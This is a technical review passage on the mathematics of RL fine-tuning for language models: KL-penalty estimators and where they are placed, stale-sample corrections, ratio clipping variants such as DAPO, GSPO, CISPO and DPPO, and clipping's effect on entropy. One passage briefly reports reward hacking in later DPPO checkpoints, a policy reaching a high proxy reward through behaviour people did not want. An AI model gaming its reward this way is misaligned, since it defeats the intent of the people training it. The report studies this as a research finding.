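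Putting $k$ in the reward produces the first term of the gradient. The software holds the samples fixed when it differentiates the loss, so putting $k$ there produces only the second. In general, each placement leaves out one of the two terms, so an estimator with the right average can still give a biased gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025) warn in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

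The gradient sizes are easy to work out for the yes/no model if a single logit sets the probability of "yes". A positive gradient means the penalty pushes this probability down from 90% towards the reference.

| Implementation | Average gradient of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Exact KL | 0.198 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.198 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.198 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 |
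| K3 in the reward | −0.202 |
| K3 in both | 0.198 |

**K1.** The reference policy is constant, so the gradient of K1 is $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. K1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty, whatever the value of β. It is the same as subtracting β from every token's advantage, which only adds noise. Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, because the term this omits is the one that averages to zero.

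Differentiating K2 gives $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$, the same gradient that K1 produces when it is used in the reward. K2 therefore has the right gradient even though its average does not equal the KL divergence. Liu and colleagues present this equivalence as new, but Tang and Munos had derived K2's gradient in June 2025. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, stated the same result that month.

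**K3.** Differentiating K3 gives $(1-w)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. The 1 averages out, and multiplying by $w$ turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[w\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of forward KL. (Tang and Munos swap the names "forward" and "reverse".) They also point out that the result is accidental. Engineers add the term $w-1$ only to reduce noise, but it supplies the whole penalty. Multiplying it by any number λ leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the gradient by λ.

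The change of direction moves the optimum. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C and β = 0.25, a policy trained with K3 in the loss would settle at the forward-KL optimum and give the worst answer 11.2% of the time instead of 2.5%. Tang and Munos tested this kind of prediction on a policy choosing among 100 options, and the policy converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one.

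Using K3 in the loss also gives tokens the wrong weights. If the reference gives a token a probability of 1% and the policy gives it 50%, the correct weight is the log-ratio, 3.91, but K3's weight is 0.98 and can never exceed 1. If the reference gives a token 50% and the policy gives it 0.1%, the correct weight is −6.2 and K3's is −499. K3 therefore corrects too weakly when the policy makes a token much more likely than the reference does, and occasionally far too strongly when the policy makes one much less likely. That is an odd fit for RLHF, where the main worry is a policy that starts writing text that is improbable under the reference.

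Putting K3 in the reward is even worse in this example, because its gradient has the wrong sign. The policy gives "no" a lower probability than the reference does. K1 gives that answer a bonus of 1.61β, which pushes its probability back up, but K3 is never negative and gives it a penalty of 2.39β, which pushes its probability down further. The sign is not always wrong, since it depends on which answers the policy has moved towards, but putting K3 in the reward can drive a policy away from its reference.

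### Long responses

So far a response has been a single choice. In a long response, each token also affects which tokens come next, and the KL at those later positions is part of the total. Tang and Munos give the full gradient as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\rho^{\text{ref}}_s\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\rho^{\text{ref}}_s$ is the probability of token $s$ under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Each token answers for its own log-ratio and for all the later ones. A loss computed separately at each token keeps only the term $s=t$.

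Suppose the first token is A or B, and the policy and the reference each give both options a probability of 50%. After A, their distributions are identical. After B, the policy outputs "yes" 90% of the time and the reference 50%. The policy could lower its total KL by choosing A more often, and the full gradient for the first token's logit is 0.092. A token-level loss gives a gradient of zero for that logit, because the two first-token distributions are the same.

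Liu and colleagues' proof of the K2 result treats the whole response as one action. Code that applies K2 to each token separately omits the KL from later tokens, so it no longer matches K1 in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* likewise argues that each token's weight should include the KL from later tokens. K3 applied token by token follows the gradient of forward KL at each position, but it averages over responses sampled from the policy, whereas a true forward KL would average over responses sampled from the reference. According to Tang and Munos, this isn't even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses. The forward-KL optimum therefore describes K3 exactly only when the response is a single action.

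Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue against using the full gradient when reasoning traces are long and rewards are reliable. They argue that penalising each token for the KL of later tokens does not help in that setting, and that the KL belongs in the loss, token by token. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their method scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. But their method also replaced the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy and computed the KL exactly over the most likely tokens, so the gain doesn't show whether putting the KL in the loss is better.

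### Does the bias show up in training?

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the most direct tests, starting with a model small enough to have a known gradient. It writes sequences of zeros and ones, and the probability that the next digit is 1 is

$$p_t = \sigma(a + b\,c_{t-1}),$$

where $c_{t-1}$ counts the ones so far. The reference has the same form with different values of $a$ and $b$. The researchers estimated the gradient with respect to $a$ and $b$ in 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. K1 in the reward had little bias. K3 in the reward had the most, and K3 in the loss had both high bias and high variance. K1 in the loss had relatively low variance but a large bias, as it must if it averages zero.

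They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every update used fresh samples, with five responses per prompt, and each response's baseline was the average reward of the other four.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
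| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Biased, similar to forward KL | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether it was stable at 0.1. Where training stayed stable, Qwen performed about as well as with no KL penalty, as expected from the mathematics. Liu and colleagues also found nearly indistinguishable curves with K1 in the loss and with no penalty, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.5. In their 7-billion-parameter run, the model trained with K1 in the loss drifted further from the reference late in training than the model trained without a penalty.

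Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to high bias and variance. The reversed sign in the yes/no example suggests more specifically that the penalty sometimes rewarded drift, though they did not test this.

In practice, the most important comparison is between the two stable configurations, K1 in the reward (the older RLHF recipe) and K3 in the loss (GRPO's). After 250 steps, K1 in the reward did better on both models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gain averaged 6.21% on two sets of maths problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients help out-of-domain performance. But Llama gained 15.94% on maths and 3.65% on science, so only Qwen gained more out of domain.

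In a shorter run on Qwen, they also put K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. Both versions did better than K3 in the loss alone. K3 in both places did best on the science questions, and K1 in the reward alone did best on maths. This is good evidence that the gradient matters and that K3 is not a bad formula in itself.

It is less clear which part of the gradient matters, because the experiments change two things at once. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss differ in the direction of the KL and in whether they count future tokens. The same β can also give penalties of different strengths. In the yes/no example, the gradient from K3 in the loss is twice as large as it should be. Performance fell as β rose in these runs, so an estimator could perform worse just because its penalty was stronger. The researchers measured entropy and forward KL during training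 and found that neither directly explained the difference in performance.

Tang and Munos avoided the problem of unequal strength by plotting reward against the KL actually reached. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss gave nearly the same curve as the correct token-level gradient. They attribute this to the two directions of KL being almost equal while the policy stays close to the reference. To test the gradients far from the reference, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while K3 reduced it only a little. The full gradient, which includes the effect on future tokens, reduced it faster than either.

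A correct gradient does not guarantee a better model. Liu and colleagues compared K2 and K3 in the loss at β = 0.5, more than ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. K2, the more faithful implementation of the penalty, kept the policy closer to the reference and made training smoother. But on maths benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.6% with K2, 31.4% with K3 and 41.4% with no KL penalty. The penalty was too strong for the task. Shah and colleagues also got the best results without a KL penalty when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs.

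### Stale samples and the missing weight

All these derivations assume fresh samples. After the first step on a batch, an average over its responses is no longer an average over the current policy. PPO and GRPO correct the reward term by multiplying it by the probability ratio $\rho_t$. A penalty inside the reward gets the same correction, along with the clipping. GRPO's separate KL term does not, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, pointed out. They correct it by weighting each token's K3:

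$$\rho_t\,K3_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\left(w_t - 1 - \log w_t\right).$$

Suppose the sampling policy output "yes" 80% of the time and the current policy outputs it 90% of the time. Unweighted K3 averages 0.59 instead of 0.37, and its gradient in the loss is 0.76, nearly four times the correct value. Weighted K3 gives the correct average of 0.37 and gradient of 0.198.

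The weight matters even on fresh samples, where it equals 1, because its derivative is not zero. By the product rule, differentiating $\rho_t\,K3_t$ on those samples gives $K3_t\,\nabla\log\pi + \nabla K3_t$. Including the first term lowers the gradient in the yes/no example from 0.400 to the correct 0.198. Omitting the weight therefore affected even runs like *DeepSeekMath*'s, which made one update per batch. Zhang and Ba use the same method, multiplying K3 by the policy's probability divided by a frozen copy of itself. If an engineer adds the weight but tells the software to treat it as a constant, training will correct for stale samples but still follow the gradient of forward KL.

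K1 in the loss does more harm when samples are stale, because its average gradient is no longer zero. Minimising $\log\pi$ on responses from the sampling policy makes those responses less likely, so the term pushes the current policy away from the sampling policy, and more strongly with each extra step on the same batch. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the loss was more unstable when they reused batches. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a similar failure in language models that generate text by gradually refining it instead of writing from left to right. With K1 in the loss, training went well at first and then collapsed, and the estimated KL fell far below zero, although a true KL is never negative. Training with K2 remained stable.

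Even the weighted K3 is correct only token by token. Correcting for the whole response would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000. Shah and colleagues say that practical code omits this correction because such weights have high variance.

The paper therefore tested stale samples in asynchronous training, where one set of machines generates responses while another updates the policy. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with β = 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly, how many updates the sampling policy lags behind). Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, and unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and K1 in the reward again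 scored higher than K3 in the loss on every evaluation. All of these gradients are biased when samples are stale, so bias alone cannot explain which runs stayed stable, but both stable configurations pull the policy back towards the reference.

There is little direct evidence on how much the missing weight hurts performance. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with their corrected objectives and scored 47% to 53% on the AIME 2025 maths competition at the final step, compared with 34% for GRPO and 45% for DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty. But their methods also filtered prompts by difficulty, used a wider clipping range than GRPO and periodically reset the reference. On AIME 2024, one of their forward-KL versions scored 59% and the matching reverse-KL version 45%, so the best score there clearly did not come from getting the intended direction right.

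### Who has adopted the corrections?

DeepSeek introduced the unweighted K3 with GRPO, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a large open-weight model, adopts the weighted version. The report says that the original gave huge weights to tokens that were much less likely under the policy than under the reference, and that the resulting noisy updates accumulated and made training unstable. It adds that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. Other researchers still use the unweighted version. *expo* (May 2026), a training method, follows *DeepSeekMath* in using it and describes it as unbiased, which is true of its average on fresh samples.

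Training libraries mostly let the user choose the estimator and where to place it. Tang and Munos named TRL and Open Instruct in 2025 as projects that the errors might affect. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward in three other libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and note that a fourth, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenRLHF has also added K2 in the loss. ProRL's long training runs used K2 in the loss too, while periodically resetting the reference. Readers therefore can't infer much about the penalty from a published value of β unless the paper also gives the estimator, its placement and whether the code differentiates the weight.

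## What does ratio clipping do to an update?

Clipping biases the gradient on purpose, whereas most of the biases in the KL penalty are coding mistakes. Clipping chooses which tokens to drop from an update using a ratio of probabilities, which in a language model is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved.

### Four cases

For a single token with probability ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, PPO maximises

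$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

Inside the clipping range, both terms equal $\rho A$, and the gradient is $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi$. Outside it, the second term is constant, so the token has a gradient only when the first term is smaller.

| Advantage | Ratio | Smaller term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 + ε | (1 + ε)A | Zero |
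| Positive | Below 1 − ε | ρA | Raises the probability |
| Negative | Above 1 + ε | ρA | Lowers the probability |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε | (1 − ε)A | Zero |

In the two cases with zero gradient, the token's probability has already moved far in the direction the advantage favours. In the other two, it has moved the wrong way, usually because updates to other tokens changed the same parameters, and the token's own gradient still pushes it back. Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic estimate because it ignores a change in the ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

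The clipping parameter ε is not a hard limit on how much a probability can change, because clipping sets the gradient to zero but does not pull the policy back. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.19. The token still gets a full update, which might take its ratio to 1.5. The ratio then stays above 1.2 unless something else lowers it, and updates to other tokens can move it even further.

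Clipping also does nothing on the first update from a batch if the sampling and training probabilities match, but engineers usually split a large batch into minibatches and update the policy after each one. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made 16 updates per batch, so the policy had changed 15 times before the last one.

### Relative and absolute change

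The clipping range limits the percentage change in a token's probability. *DAPO* points out that with ε = 0.2, a token that starts at 0.01 loses its upward gradient at 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.90, the limit is 1.08. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never stops this token, or any other that starts above 0.83, from rising.

Rare tokens also reach the clipping limit sooner. Raising a token's logit by 0.18 moves its probability from 0.01 to 0.012, a ratio of 1.2, which is right at the limit. The same increase moves a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.915, a ratio of only 1.02.

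*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) gives a sharper contrast. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, far outside any normal clipping range, even though its probability has changed by less than 0.001. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 changes about 190 times as much, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the range.

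The usual measure of the total shift is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes over all tokens. It can also be written as an average over the sampling policy:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\big| = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[|\rho(a)-1|\big].$$

PPO's test compares $|\rho-1|$ with ε only for the token the model sampled, so it estimates the average over all possible tokens from a single draw. The estimate is noisiest when that token is rare. Rare tokens come up fairly often. In text sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, 7.8% of tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*).

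Clipping mainly affects unlikely tokens. In ByteDance's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, and Qi and colleagues found that clipped tokens were typically below 0.15. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, found that many were words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning. After the first update, clipping stopped these tokens from contributing to the gradient. According to the MiniMax team, this is why long reasoning failed to develop under GRPO.

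Qi and colleagues listed the 50 tokens that clipping removed most often from a 4-billion-parameter model's good answers. They conclude that clipping removes tokens critical to the task, but the list is weak evidence that it singles out reasoning words. The list includes "Wait", "Next" and "Since", but also "the", "in" and a comma, and it doesn't adjust for how often each token occurs.

### What the bias costs and what it buys

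A small example shows the bias. Suppose the sampling policy gives the correct one-token answer 1% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. The correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns 0. An earlier update on the same batch has raised the correct answer's probability to 1.3%. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that answer's logit is 0.013 × 0.987, or 0.0128.

Weighting the old samples by their probability ratios, with the average reward of 0.01 as a baseline, gives the true gradient on average. Nearly all of it comes from the correct answer. That answer's ratio is 1.3, so clipping removes its contribution and leaves 0.00013, a hundredth of the true gradient. Collecting more samples would not help, because the clipped estimate is wrong on average.

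The next batch resets the ratio to 1, so the policy can still learn the answer, but more slowly. If each batch raised the probability by 20%, going from 1% to 50% would take 22 batches.

Clipping lets engineers reuse samples with less risk of badly degrading the policy. In PPO's robotics tests, clipping did far better than no safeguard, scoring 0.82 with ε set to 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1, and 0.70 with 0.3. The best KL penalty towards the previous policy scored 0.74, so having some limit on the step mattered much more than which kind was used.

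Some language model training runs also seem to need a limit on updates. When Yao and colleagues trained without one, results got worse during training in three of six settings, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on competition maths fell from 0.25 to 0.17. In some of the other settings, training without a limit worked well and clipping made the results worse. Clipping also doesn't guarantee stable training. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained with GRPO on increasingly stale samples and found that clipping removed more tokens while training became less stable and could collapse.

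There is a theoretical argument for limiting the step. Qi and colleagues prove that the true improvement in expected reward is at least the improvement in PPO's unclipped objective minus

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2,$$

where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward, $T$ the maximum response length and $D_{\max}$ the largest total variation distance at any token. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a reward of at most 1 and a distance of just 0.001, the subtracted term is about 2. The reward can't change by that much, so the bound guarantees nothing. It gives a reason to measure steps by total variation, but whether a particular threshold is safe is a matter for experiment.

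### Ratios that differ from 1 before training

Large training systems use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two programs give slightly different probabilities because of rounding and implementation differences. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer gives it 0.013, the ratio is 1.3 before the first update, and clipping removes the token's upward gradient from that update.

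In MiniMax-M1's training, the mismatch stopped the reward from rising. *MiniMax-M1* traces most of the error to the output layer. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from just over 0.9 to over 0.99, and the reward then rose.

Engineers often avoid the problem by recomputing the sampled tokens' probabilities with the training program and using those as $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Ratios then start at 1, but the responses still came from the generator's slightly different distribution. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) includes a baseline that uses importance weights to correct for this mismatch and clips around a separately refreshed copy of the training model.

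### Wider limits

*DAPO* makes the smallest change to the rule. Its "Clip-Higher" raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, so a token with probability 1% can rise to 1.28% in one batch. At that rate, it would reach 50% in 16 batches instead of 22. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit because loosening it would let updates push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to zero.

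Adding Clip-Higher raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 36% to 38%. The full set of changes raised it from 30% to 50%. AIME has 30 questions, so two percentage points is less than one question. The stronger evidence for Clip-Higher is its effect on entropy, which the next section covers.

Later work disagrees about the lower limit. Xi and colleagues found that loosening it hurt performance. Their method adjusts both limits at each update until tokens with positive advantages supply a chosen share of the objective. Qi and colleagues experimented with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing limits only for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1. Removing both limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit made little difference to learning speed, and removing only the lower one sped up early learning, but performance eventually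 declined.

### Clipping whole responses

The reward belongs to a whole response, so Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that clipping should too. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

If $s$ leaves the range in the direction the advantage favours, the whole response drops out of the update. Averaging over many tokens keeps $s$ very close to 1, so the limits are only 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the GRPO baseline.

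GSPO trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model more efficiently than GRPO, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some parts of the network, called experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts used for the same response had changed, which made token ratios fluctuate widely. GRPO converged properly only when the researchers forced the model to reuse its earlier choice of experts, and GSPO did not need this. Zheng and colleagues also expect GSPO to tolerate the mismatch between generator and trainer, but they did not test this.

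The GSPO paper attributes the gain to a sounder use of importance sampling, the method of reweighting old samples to estimate an average under a new policy. That explanation is doubtful, because the correct weight for a response is the full ratio and GSPO uses its $|y|$-th root, $s$. The two can differ greatly. Over 10,000 tokens, an $s$ of 1.0004 corresponds to a full ratio of about 55. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights from a close variant of GSPO but kept the clipping, and the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. This preliminary test on one model suggests that most of the gain comes from the clipping.

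*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises GSPO for discarding well-behaved tokens along with the others, and for averaging away large local changes. A response of 1,000 tokens can show both problems. If one token triples in probability and the rest stay the same, $s$ is 1.0011, and with a positive advantage all 1,000 tokens lose their gradient. If instead one token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, $s$ is 0.9998 and every token keeps its gradient.

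### Keeping every token

MiniMax's answer was to clip the weight instead of the objective. Its method, CISPO, maximises the average over tokens of

$$\text{sg}\big[\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big]\,A\,\log\pi,$$

where sg tells the software to treat the weight as a constant. Every token then keeps a gradient, and a large ratio only stops adding to its size. In the example with the correct answer at 1.3%, a cap of 3 leaves the weight of 1.3 alone and CISPO gives the exact gradient. Capping larger ratios still causes some bias, as *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges.

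On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with CISPO matched DAPO's score in half as many steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the best final performance among recent algorithms. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax's later models still use CISPO.

CISPO has no point at which a token stops pushing the policy away from the one that generated the samples. If a token has a positive advantage and its probability has already risen, it gets a larger weight, so its probability rises faster. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes this loop in PPO too. PPO ends the loop when the probability ratio reaches 1 + ε, while CISPO only caps the weight. The weights also correct for samples drawn from an older policy, so removing them would bring back a different bias.

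Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. CISPO and an uncapped version both collapsed as the gap between the generator's and trainer's probabilities grew, and CISPO collapsed sooner. This does not directly contradict MiniMax's success, because the MiniMax team had reduced the mismatch, while Qi and colleagues deliberately used a low-precision number format to expose numerical instability.

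### Limiting the shift in probability

Qi and colleagues' own method, DPPO, keeps PPO's structure but replaces the distance in its test. A token loses its gradient when

$$A(\rho-1) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad D > \delta.$$

The first condition holds when the update would push the sampled token's probability further from its value under the sampling policy. $D$ is a divergence between the two policies at that position. Computing it over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses two categories, the sampled token and everything else, which reduces total variation to $|\pi-\pi_{\text{old}}|$. Another version uses KL divergence on the same two categories. Also tracking the 20 most likely tokens made little difference.

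The formulas determine where each rule removes a token's gradient:

| Rule | Token at 0.01, positive advantage | Token at 0.99, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.79 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.0128 | 0.79 |
| CISPO | Never | Never |
| DPPO, total variation, δ = 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| DPPO, total variation, δ = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| DPPO, KL, δ = 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

DPPO lets the probabilities of rare tokens change far more than PPO does. Qi and colleagues say that it also restrains common tokens, but with total variation and δ = 0.2, the setting in most of their larger runs, it lets a common token's probability fall about as far as PPO does. Any advantage over clipping in those runs must have come almost entirely from the looser limit on rare tokens. The KL version limits common tokens more tightly.

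In the test on 1,460 problems, DPPO trained stably to nearly perfect accuracy. To find out why the other methods collapsed, the researchers removed all limits on updates, then blocked only updates on tokens with negative advantages whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them stabilised training. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not stabilise it. This is good evidence that a few extreme updates caused the collapse, at least in this small model.

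The choice of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ mattered as much as the choice of distance. The stable run collapsed when DPPO measured divergence from recomputed probabilities instead of the generator's own. A PPO-style method that clipped around recomputed probabilities also failed. Using the generator's probabilities also avoids the recomputation, reportedly cutting training costs by about 25%.

DPPO trained more stably and reached higher scores than GRPO with Clip-Higher in five larger maths experiments. Qi and colleagues also tested it with a learned reward model, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. After 150 steps on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges open-ended answers, DPPO won 80.9% of comparisons after adjustment for length, and GRPO won 77.1%. DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3 by step 450, but later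 checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. A less restrictive update rule helps the policy reach a high proxy reward sooner, whether or not people want the behaviour that earns it.

### Smooth penalties and better predictions

DPPO still only stops pushing once a token has gone too far. Its successor DRPO, from Yao and colleagues, multiplies each token's gradient by

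$$1 - \text{sign}\big(A(\rho-1)\big)\,\frac{|\pi-\pi_{\text{old}}|}{\delta}.$$

As a token's probability moves away from its value under the sampling policy, this weight shrinks to zero at the threshold and then turns negative, which reverses the gradient and pulls the probability back. In six settings, DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods. A version that acted only beyond the threshold did about as well, which suggests that pulling probabilities back provides most of the benefit.

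The paper gives the threshold δ as 12.5, which is worth checking before repeating the experiment. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so with δ = 12.5 the weight in the formula above would never fall below 0.92, and nothing would pull the policy back. The 12.5 may be a coefficient in the code rather than δ itself.

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also replaces the cut-off with a smooth penalty, but on $(\rho-1)^2$. It reports average gains of up to 17% over clipping methods, with about half as many sampled responses. Yao and colleagues object that the penalty still depends on ratios. The squared term is 9,801 for the token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, and 0.04 for the one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

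Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, change DPPO's other condition, the test of direction. Raising one token lowers others, so an update can move the sampled token further from its old probability while bringing the distribution as a whole closer. For a sampled token $k$, they show that a small step raising its probability changes $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$ in proportion to

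$$(\pi_k-\pi_{\text{old},k}) - \sum_i \pi_i\,(\pi_i-\pi_{\text{old},i}).$$

Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 under the sampling policy and now have 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The sampled token is the third, and its advantage is positive. PPO and DPPO would both block the update because the token's probability has already risen by half. But the expression equals 0.05 − 0.23 = −0.18, so raising that probability further would reduce the divergence, mainly by taking probability from the first token. The new rule keeps the update, and Zhou and colleagues report that it improves training across several model sizes and numerical precisions.

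## Can clipping train something the reward does not ask for?

Clipping does not remove tokens from an update at random, so it might push a model in a consistent direction of its own. This effect is hard to see in ordinary training because the reward also changes the model. Several groups of researchers have therefore replaced the reward with a coin flip. Every policy then has the same expected reward and the true gradient is zero, so any change that persists when averaged over many runs must come from the training procedure.

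### The two limits and entropy

Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning. If it falls too far, the model gives nearly the same response every time and stops discovering better ones. Researchers call this entropy collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the fall in entropy to clipping.

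Their argument uses a token's surprisal, $-\log\pi$, which is large for rare tokens. Entropy $H$ is the average surprisal. With random rewards and a simplified update rule, one small step changes the entropy at a given position in proportion to

$$p_{\text{low}}\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi \mid \rho<1-\varepsilon]-H\big)\;-\;p_{\text{high}}\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi \mid \rho>1+\varepsilon]-H\big).$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the chance that a token sampled from the current policy has a probability ratio below the clipping range, and $p_{\text{high}}$ is the chance that its ratio is above the range. Each bracket is positive if those tokens have above-average surprisal. When this holds, the lower limit raises entropy by stopping updates that would make rare tokens less likely, while the upper limit lowers entropy by stopping updates that would make them more likely.

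Suppose one token has a probability of 0.90 and ten others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.56 nats, and each rare token has a surprisal of 4.6 nats. The common token can't reach the upper clipping limit, so that limit affects only the rare tokens and lowers entropy.

Clipping can have the opposite effect on entropy for other distributions. If one token has a probability of 0.3 and 700 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is 5.2 nats and the common token's surprisal is only 1.2. Clipping increases in that token's probability would raise entropy. Park and colleagues therefore attribute the usual pattern to the way pretrained models put most of the probability on a few tokens.

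The proof assumes that every token in every context has its own adjustable logit, and it ignores the optimiser used in real training. But a second simplified update rule gives the same qualitative result, and Park and colleagues controlled entropy in real maths training by changing the two clipping limits. Preventing entropy collapse this way also made it more likely that at least one of several attempts at a problem would succeed. The theory fits *DAPO*'s earlier finding that Clip-Higher counteracts entropy collapse.

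### Why standard settings lose entropy

With ε = 0.2 on both sides, the two effects don't cancel, because the downward pull on a token that has risen is stronger than the upward pull on one that has fallen by the same amount. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.02 under the sampling policy and random updates have raised it to 0.026, a ratio of 1.3. Half of its samples have an advantage of +1 and half have −1. Clipping removes the upward pushes and keeps the downward ones, which have a weight of 1.3, so the average push is −0.65. If the updates had instead lowered the probability to 0.014, a ratio of 0.7, the average push would be +0.35, just over half as strong.

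A rare token's logit also has to rise by only 0.18 to reach the upper limit, but fall by 0.22 to reach the lower one. Small losses of entropy can then build up from batch to batch.

A real reward often lowers entropy further. In Park and colleagues' analysis, this happens when more likely tokens tend to have higher advantages, as they do if the model's most likely answers are usually right.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of clipping by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on coin-flip rewards. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

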